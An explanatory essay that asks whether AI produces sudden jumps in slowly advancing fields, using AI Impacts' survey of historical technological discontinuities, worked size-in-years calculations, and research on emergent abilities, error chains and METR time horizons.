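# Has AI caused sudden jumps in fields that used to advance slowly?

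## What counts as a sudden jump, and how to measure one

Some observers hold that when artificial intelligence (AI) arrives in a field that has advanced slowly for decades, the field suddenly jumps ahead. They often cite three examples. In chess and Go, programs overtook the best human players, and later programs learned strategy by playing against themselves. In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which laboratories had previously worked out slowly by experiment. In combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that deals with counting and arranging separate objects, an OpenAI model in May 2026 refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine described the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), a post on the science blog 4 gravitons, presents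 all three examples as one story, in which experts in each field that AI has not yet reached explain why theirs is different.

Whether AI has caused sudden jumps matters for forecasting. Forecasters usually predict a field's progress by extending its past rate, and this method fails when there is a jump. A result expected in 2060 might arrive next year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, began its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) with this worry. The group argued that if advanced AI comes through a large jump, it is more likely to arrive sooner than predicted and to bring large shifts in power. If progress is smooth, people can use existing trends to anticipate it.

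### Steps, trend breaks and fast growth

People call at least three patterns "sudden". In each row of the table below, a hypothetical metric (the quantity chosen to represent progress in a field) starts at 100.

| Pattern | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 148 | 150 | 152 | 154 | 156 |
| Trend break | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 116 | 126 | 136 | 146 | 156 |
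| Fast smooth growth | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 759 | 1,139 | 1,709 | 2,563 |

In the top row, one event in year 4 adds 42 points at once, after which the metric goes back to gaining 2 points a year. A discontinuity, or jump, is a single event like this that moves a measure of progress further than the earlier trend would have moved it in many years. The middle row shows a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress, in this case from 2 points a year to 10. It catches up with the top row by year 8 and is ahead from then on. The bottom row grows by 50 percent every year. It gains four times as much in year 4 as the top row does, but this isn't a jump, because anyone who had noticed the growth rate could have predicted the whole row.

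Progress in AI itself is an example of a real change in slope. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared. For models without reasoning, the rate is 6 points a year. A change like that can transform a field within a few years, even if no single release looks like a leap.

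### Size in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by asking how long the earlier trend would have needed to cover the same ground. For a trend that rises in a straight line,

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value the trend predicted}}{\text{earlier yearly rate}}$$

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new development takes it to 800, which is 190 above the trend, or 95 years of progress at 2 a year. By the same calculation, the step in the table equals 20 years of progress, and the first fast year of the trend break equals only 4.

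Where a metric grows by a constant percentage, the ratio between the new value and the predicted one takes the place of the difference:

$$\text{size in years} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{new value}}{\text{value the trend predicted}}\right)$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two values. Expressing jumps in years of earlier progress lets us compare measures with different units, such as a ship's tonnage and a chess rating. AI Impacts reports only jumps of ten years or more, and calls those of a hundred years or more "large".

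The rules for choosing the earlier trend matter more than the arithmetic. The researchers take the average rate between two points in the record. They assume the trend is linear or exponential unless the data clearly show another shape, and they prefer exponential when in doubt. They accept that a new, faster trend has begun only after two surprising points in a row. They also count years without progress against a jump, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes exactly the progress expected for that century, the jump's size is zero.

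A metric that goes from zero to one has no earlier rate, so the formula returns infinity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases, giving the example of the first scooter of a particular brand, which raised the number of those scooters in the world from zero to one. Proving a famous conjecture that has been open for eighty years is also a move from zero to one, so it has no size in years. Measuring a jump in mathematics therefore requires counting many problems with dates attached. METR's *Q* (2026), an AI evaluator's survey of how much discovery has sped up, rates even Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems as too sparse for this purpose.

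Some records are also too sparse or uneven for the calculation to be reliable. In those cases, a new point that misses the extended trend line by fifty years is not very surprising. AI Impacts therefore has a researcher judge whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend. If it does, they call it robust, meaning that it remains a jump under any reasonable way of extending the earlier trend. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts the Pyramid of Djoser as robust because it stood 62.5 metres tall, when the record had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. The Meidum Pyramid, the next to hold the record, is also a large jump according to the formula, but Grace does not count it as robust because the trend was unclear after Djoser.

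### Two worked cases: explosives and a steamship

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT that do the same work as one kilogram of that explosive. By Grace's figures, the highest factor rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

If the earlier trend was linear, the rate was 1.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0015 a year. The jump exceeded that trend by about 4,498, which is some 3 million years of progress at that rate. If the trend was exponential, a fourfold rise in a thousand years means a doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is a 2,250-fold increase, or about 11.1 doublings, which would take roughly 5,600 years.

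AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, also assuming exponential progress. Rounding could explain the difference. The group's data run from about 800 to 1942, which is more than a thousand years, and *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that in 1940 no one had yet made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. With 1.8 as the best earlier value and a span of 1,142 years, the exponential calculation gives almost exactly 7,000 years.

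The straight-line and exponential estimates differ by a factor of more than 500, and two endpoints aren't enough to show which is right. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but any sensible reading of the earlier record still shows one. AI Impacts also tried a linear trend, and an exponential without the early gunpowder figure, and both times found a jump equal to more than three thousand years of earlier progress. Progress also sped up after the jump. By 1960 the best weapon was 5 million times as effective as TNT, a further ten doublings in fifteen years, or one every eighteen months, compared with one every five centuries under the old trend.

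The *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship of 1858, is a harder case. Its tonnage was 22,990 in "builder's old measurement", an estimate of cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest line-of-battle ships, because the researchers had no long series for ships in general. The comparison is reasonable, since the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. If the navy's trend was exponential, the *Great Eastern* came 416 years early by tonnage and 407 years early by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. Figures that high imply that the record had been growing by only about 0.4 percent a year.

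But the navy's ships had not grown at a constant percentage. Their growth was itself speeding up, and a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite date, fits them well. For tonnage the curve is

$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

with *c* and *d* constants. The denominator shrinks to zero in about 1869, when the predicted ship becomes infinitely large. Every finite ship is therefore due before 1869, and a ship of 1858 can be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* scores 11 by tonnage and 13 by displacement. A ship ten times its size would have scored hardly any more.

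Neither figure is very reliable on its own. The hyperbola cannot have held for long, since it predicts an infinitely large ship in 1869. Grace keeps the *Great Eastern* on the list of large robust jumps, but its place is debatable on the stricter reading of "robust", because the hyperbola was a reasonable curve to draw in 1858. Another way to measure the jump, which needs no curve, is to see how long other ships took to catch up. They passed the *Great Eastern* in length in 1899, in gross tonnage in 1901 and in passenger capacity in 1913. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* also put the jump at about 40 years, based on length. This measure is flawed too, because the ship lost money and other owners had little reason to build one like it.

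### How the metric can create or hide a jump

Researchers have to choose what to plot before they choose a curve. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts lists eight candidates, from the cotton that a machine can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions to the number of injuries among workers. The atomic bomb was a huge jump in energy per kilogram but may have been no advance in energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, the explosive energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 from TNT itself, $16,800 from one additional early atomic bomb, and $111,000 from the average bomb up to 1946, including development costs. The evidence is weak because no long series of prices exists and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. Still, AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* plausibly suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about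 most, because they look for every small improvement there.

For the first transatlantic telegraph cable, also from 1858, the size of the jump depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts calculates a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

Pass marks create jumps of their own. Suppose that a system's underlying skill rises from 40 to 45, 50, 55 and 60 in successive years, and that a test counts only scores above 52. The public record then reads fail, fail, fail, pass, pass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general case as

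$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

where *Z* is the hidden continuous score of a model of size *s*, *τ* is the pass mark, and *A* is the ability that the test reports. Its advice is to look for a continuous score before claiming that an ability appeared suddenly. The same reasoning lay behind a well-known argument of 2023, by Schaeffer and colleagues, that the abrupt new abilities reported in large language models were products of the scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts this for some cases but not for all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures.

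No test score can exceed 100 percent, so a system far better than its predecessors may look only a little better on a test they had nearly mastered. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, treats this as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI's index shows recent progress as a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, shows it as an exponential. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes, and that nobody knows which axis is right. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, had already objected on similar grounds to reading slopes and turning points off test scores.

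The size-in-years measure is still usable despite this objection, but its results depend on which curve is fitted to past progress. Once a curve is chosen, relabelling the axis changes nothing, because the curve still reaches each value on the same date. The exponential formula is the straight-line formula applied to logarithms, so choosing between them means choosing a scale, and with explosives that choice changed the result by almost 3 million years. A badly chosen curve can also make ordinary progress look like a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and forecast that growth would level off. The next model exceeded that forecast, but its result was less surprising when compared with the old exponential trend.

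Whether a trend break appears also depends on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four metrics of AI capability, but a single straight line was the best fit for the fourth. The fourth metric comes from a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the disagreement may reflect the test as much as the models. A claimed jump or trend break is more credible when it appears on several metrics that people had reason to care about beforehand.

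### Capability, output and wider effects

Much of the argument over AI and sudden progress comes from confusing three quantities: AI capability, a field's output, and wider effects. Capability is how well a system performs a task. Output is how fast the field produces results, such as proofs, protein structures or repaired software. Wider effects are what those results change outside the field. Each quantity needs its own metric and its own earlier trend for comparison, because a jump in one need not cause a jump in the next.

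In July 2021, AlphaFold gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures almost at once. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that laboratories still determined structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and that there was no sign so far of a shift in early drug development.

Disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose steeply in 2026, but they are an imperfect guide to AI capability. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model's release. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, METR counted 6 disclosures in all of 2025 and 39 by early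 August 2026, at least 18 of them AI discoveries. But METR points out that people may simply be spending far more money on the search.

Changes outside the field are harder to see. METR quotes figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10 percent. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw after its disclosure, so growth in exploitation may yet catch up with growth in disclosures.

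## How often technologies jumped before AI, and what caused it

Jumps in fields that use AI are remarkable only if jumps are rare without it. The most detailed evidence on how rare they are comes from AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, the source of the explosives and steamship examples above. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. Most came from readers, friends, and questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and the researchers found a few by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. AI Impacts (2015) also offered $50 to $500 for an example. By 2020 the researchers had used historical data to examine 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths (Grace's summary gives the total once as 37), and had yet to start or finish investigating about fifty suggestions.

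AI Impacts found 88 jumps in these trends that were each worth at least ten years of earlier progress. The jumps came from 63 events, because one event can produce jumps in several metrics. Grace judged ten of the events to be robust and worth more than a century of earlier progress.

| Event | Date | Metric | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
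| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
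| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), some pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009). The other 48 departed from the researchers' best guess at the trend, often by more than a century, but the trend was too unclear for this to mean much. For example, Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but the earlier trend is based on only two voyages, about five centuries apart.

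Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a robust jump. One was image recognition. In the first two years of the annual ImageNet contest, every program mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend in the raw error rate, four years ahead if every halving of the error counts equally, and six years ahead on the inverse of the error rate. These figures are uncertain because they rest on only two earlier contests. Also, on the raw error rate, a program could barely have reached the ten-year threshold. The record had been falling by a little over two percentage points a year, so even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead of the trend.

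The other AI trend was the Elo rating of the best chess program. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the results of their games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years' worth of progress or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump was four years' worth, in 2008, when the Swedish association that ran the tests introduced faster computers and a strong new program at about the same time.

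### New physics and a surge of money

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump from a new physical effect. Every earlier explosive released energy from chemical bonds between atoms, while fission releases vastly more energy per kilogram from inside the nucleus. AI Impacts argues that this difference in energy matters more to the jump than the chain reaction, which people often credit and which needs a minimum mass of material to sustain itself. This is persuasive, since a chain reaction that released only chemical amounts of energy would not have put the bomb thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts also argues that a similar jump could one day occur in energy storage.

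Building a bomb by 1945 took money as well as physics. Estimates of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it, range from $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars. About 90 percent went on building factories and producing the fissile material. Grace suggests that this was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research, and that by the time scientists understood nuclear weapons were possible, the weapons were already worth developing on a huge scale. There was therefore no long period of small, cheap, gradually improving nuclear explosives. Because the money and the discovery came together, we can't tell from this case how much of the jump was due to the money.

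Extra spending also puts a project fewer years ahead of the trend when the field is already growing quickly. In an online discussion of these findings, one commenter considered a secret AI project costing $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The commenter calculated that spending ten thousand times as much would put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, because the computing power used to train the largest systems was growing so fast.

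Some of the ten jumps seem to have happened because somebody wanted an extreme object that others had not thought worth building. Germany built the Paris Gun to bombard Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles into the air. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly, could hit nothing smaller than a city, and was meant mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to make one. The *Great Eastern* may be a similar case, since Grace found little explanation for its size beyond Brunel's belief that it was a good idea.

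### Entry thresholds: aircraft and missiles

Ocean liners held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until after the First World War, and had been gaining about a fifth of a knot a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across nonstop at an average of 106 knots, compared with the liners' best of 26. At the old rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives 351 years, which is roughly the result after subtracting the ten years since the last liner record.

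The Atlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because aircraft had gained enough range to cross the ocean, not because they had suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and the first aircraft flew only hundreds of feet. Aircraft therefore grew faster for sixteen years without affecting the record, and the first non-stop flight added all of that improvement at once.

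With missiles, the entry requirement itself forced a high speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be moving very fast at the start to travel far. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at the angle that carries it farthest has a horizontal speed of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is the distance. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's estimate of 7,000. The fastest aircraft that had carried a military payload across by 1945 averaged 288 knots. The first missile able to cross at all was therefore bound to beat the record by a factor of more than twenty, and the Soviet R-7 of 1957, at around 10,000 knots, was about 500 years early.

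Grace points out that an observer could have predicted this jump by plotting rockets separately from aircraft. Rockets were gaining speed faster, and their trend would have shown when they would reach intercontinental range. The jump appears only in the combined record, which excluded rockets until they reached that range.

### A new class of material

Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Mercury, the first one discovered, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (about -269°C). Over the next 75 years, researchers raised the record temperature by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists thought the leading theory, published in 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

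In 1986 researchers found a superconductor among the cuprates, a class of ceramics containing copper and oxygen. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, it worked at up to 35 kelvin. That was a jump of 26 years' progress at the earlier rate, though Grace does not count it as robust. In 1987 a second cuprate, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 140 years at the earlier rate. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

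AI Impacts describes this as a change in the rate of progress, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The later rate averages a burst and a long pause. At ordinary pressure, the record rose from 35 kelvin to about 133 in seven years, or 14 kelvin a year, and then stayed there for more than three decades. If it had kept rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, superconductors would already work above room temperature. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that a team from the laboratory and the University of Houston has now raised the record to about 150 kelvin by squeezing a cuprate to enormous pressure and releasing it quickly.

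Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in fifteen of the trends, and that in fourteen of those, such a change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump may be a warning of more fast progress to come, but cautions that this was a quick look at the data. But the warning may hold for only a short time. After Djoser's pyramid, the Egyptians raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

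### Cases chosen because they looked sudden

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump, and 53 percent had a jump of some kind. These figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because AI Impacts asked people for examples of sudden advances, paid for some of them, and then chose metrics partly because they seemed likely to contain a jump. The researchers call the result a loose upper bound. Four of the ten largest jumps also come from one subject, the speed of getting something across the Atlantic.

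The choice of metric probably inflates the total too. Sixteen of the trends measured what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful qualities, such as a ship's size, that aren't the main purpose of the product. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and none of those had a large jump. The three meant to measure overall value, including cost, had no jumps, although their data were poor. This fits the earlier suggestion that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, but features are also easier to measure, so jumps in them are easier to find.

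Poor records can also hide jumps. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of printing and every 43 years after it. AI Impacts does not count this jump as robust, because the data points are fifty or a hundred years apart and the record contains other jumps almost as large. Penicillin, though a famous advance, seems to have caused no jump in the measures examined. The steepest fall in American syphilis deaths began slightly before the drug could have been in wide use.

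### A second estimate, from fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere took fifty technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged whether its progress had been sudden. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, thirteen might have, and eighteen probably had not. Twelve of the nineteen apparent jumps looked big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA).

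Twelve of fifty is 24 percent. Sempere then assumed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, though nobody had put them through it. That leaves four in fifty, or 8 percent. Sempere also counted the years to each technology's first big jump, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1 percent chance a year for a technology that has a big jump at all. Rounding 8 percent up to 10 and multiplying by that 1 percent gives an overall chance of about 0.1 percent a year.

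One reader doubted that many of the twelve technologies had jumped in anything people had been trying hard to improve. Petroleum use may have soared, for example, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, even if the ability to heat a home doesn't suddenly improve. The MOSFET transistor was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and another commenter cited data showing that computation per dollar improved at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented. A member of the AI Impacts team noted that the group's own survey had covered eight of the fifty technologies and found jumps in three. But some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, which makes a jump somewhere in them more likely.

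One commenter raised a more basic objection, that the distinction between sudden and gradual progress is of little use because almost any development looks gradual with enough archival digging. The commenter proposed asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. Progress in large ships may have been smooth for European shipbuilders, but it would not have seemed so to the Aztecs. That is a fair question about wider effects, but it can't replace a measure of a field's own progress, because a ship can surprise people who have never seen one even if it is no better than the ships built the year before.

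### A base rate for the AI cases

A reasonable starting estimate is that about one technology in ten has a large robust jump at some point, and that the chance in any given year is about one in a thousand. AI Impacts also estimated one in a thousand per year for each trend, but its sample leans towards jumps and includes long stretches of ancient history, so the agreement with Sempere is partly luck. If all twelve of Sempere's candidates were real, the yearly chance would be closer to three in a thousand.

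At these rates, someone who followed a hundred fields for ten years should expect to see between one and three jumps of a century or more of progress, even without AI. One spectacular case, picked afterwards from the many fields where AI is used, is therefore weak evidence that AI causes jumps. Several robust cases within a few years would be much harder to explain by chance.

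## How steady AI progress can produce a sudden change in a field

A field can change suddenly even while AI improves steadily. This can happen when AI overtakes the people who had been setting the field's records, reaches the level of difficulty where most of the unsolved problems lie, or becomes reliable enough to finish long tasks without a mistake. Simple arithmetic shows how large these effects can be, and data from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough check on it.

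### When AI overtakes people

Suppose that people raise a field's record by 1 point a year and have reached 100. AI starts far behind, at 20, but gains 20 points a year. The record at time *t* is whichever result is higher:

$$R(t) = \max\{H(t),\ A(t)\}$$

Here *H* is the best human result and *A* is the best AI result.

| | Year 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 |
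| AI | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Record | 103 | 104 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Record if AI results count only above 150 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 160 | 180 |

Through year 4, AI has no effect on the record, although it improves 20 times as fast as people do. It overtakes them soon afterwards, and the record then rises by 20 points a year instead of 1. This change in slope is a trend break. If AI improves continuously, the record itself never jumps.

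The moment when AI overtakes people can still look like a jump if new AI systems come out rarely. With one system a year, as in the table, the record in year 5 is 15 points above the human trend, or 15 years of progress at the old rate. If AI improved at the same rate but a new system came out every three months, the first one to beat people would score 105 when the human trend was at 104.25, less than a year ahead.

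A real step appears when results count only if they meet a minimum standard. In the bottom row, nobody uses AI results below 150 points, so the record jumps from 106 to 160 in year 7, 53 years ahead of the human trend. For the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the minimum standard was enough range to cross the ocean.

Plotting AI's performance separately from people's can show in advance that AI will overtake them, provided that weak AI results earn a score. A chess program that loses most of its games still has an Elo rating. But a proof with a gap usually gets no credit, so in mathematics AI's record may stay at zero until shortly before it overtakes people.

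### Problems of varying difficulty

In mathematics and some other fields, progress is a count of solved problems. Suppose there are 1,000 problems whose difficulty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that AI can solve every problem below its own level of capability. If *c* is that level, in standard deviations above or below the average difficulty, the number of solvable problems is

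$$N(c) = 1000 \times \Phi(c)$$

where Φ(*c*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *c*. Now let capability rise by exactly one standard deviation per period, starting three below the average.

| Capability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems | 1 | 23 | 159 | 500 | 841 | 977 | 999 |
| Newly solvable | | 22 | 136 | 341 | 341 | 136 | 22 |

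Someone who saw only the count would think that AI had been useless, then suddenly improved, then stopped improving, even though it had improved steadily throughout.

The change is more abrupt if people have already solved the easy problems. Suppose they have solved the easiest 159. AI then solves nothing new until its capability passes −1, and in the next period it solves 341 problems that no one had been able to solve. Real fields are less tidy, because people put much more effort into some problems than others, and AI can solve easy ones that nobody had seriously attempted.

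How sudden the change is also depends on how closely the difficulties cluster. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a cluster of this kind among the 228 software tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest form,

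$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\theta$$

where *p* is the chance that an AI system of ability *α* completes a task of difficulty *θ*, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get harder. The tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. A system that can do the 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing the 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes far more improvement.

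The table assumes that AI either can or can't solve a given problem, and this is roughly true of METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the 60 percent or so expected if the attempts were independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

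### Long chains of steps

A long argument fails if any necessary step is wrong. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is

$$S = p^n$$

| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

A rise in accuracy from 95 to 99 percent would look modest on a test of single steps, but it would raise the system's success rate on a full 100-step argument from one in 170 to more than one in three. When the error rate per step is small, the number of steps that AI can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves.

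The formula underestimates how often AI succeeds when it can catch its own mistakes. If a perfect checker tested every step and allowed one retry, accuracy per step would rise from 95 percent to 99.75 percent, and success on 100 steps from 0.6 percent to 78 percent. But not all mistakes are random. The matching outcomes in METR's tests suggest that AI often fails because it can't do a particular step at all, in which case retrying doesn't help.

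Tests of hacking ability show roughly the pattern the formula predicts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the AI must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and greater improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and a new skill at one difficult step could have produced the same result.

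### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden gains of this kind in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear only in larger models and which nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from smaller ones. On the tests they collected, performance stayed close to random guessing until models reached a certain size, then rose well above it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that Wei's catalogue lists 137 abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples.

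Schaeffer and colleagues blamed the scoring in their 2023 reply. They pointed to tests that used exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. When they looked instead at the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), the improvement was smooth. The chain formula explains how smooth improvement per token can produce a sharp rise in exact-match scores. If each token is right 70 percent of the time, a ten-token answer is entirely right 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, it is right 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per token, 90 percent of the time.

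This explains how gradual improvement can produce a sudden rise, but the rise still matters, because someone who needs the product of two large numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit. Exact match may be the better metric for measuring what AI can contribute to a field, while a metric that improves smoothly is better for predicting when AI will be able to contribute.

Later work found that some jumps remain on smooth metrics too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained models repeatedly with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. As models grew, some seeds gave steady improvement and others an abrupt breakthrough. Near the size at which breakthroughs occurred, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, with few in between,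 even on a smooth metric. Because training a large model many times is expensive, the evidence comes from toy models and from language models that the researchers had partly reset and retrained.

Both sides were therefore partly right. One model can acquire a skill abruptly, while the average over many models rises gradually because the share of models with the skill grows with size. Berti and colleagues add that a sharp bend in a test score is poor evidence of a deeper change inside a model. They favour a stricter standard, under which researchers must identify an internal mechanism that explains the ability. Most of Wei's 137 abilities have not been tested against that standard.

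These charts plot performance against model size or computing power, not time. An ability that appears abruptly at a certain size will arrive abruptly in a field only if developers pass that size in one release or the next few releases come quickly.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are a better test of the idea that steady progress can have sudden effects, because they track AI over several years. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

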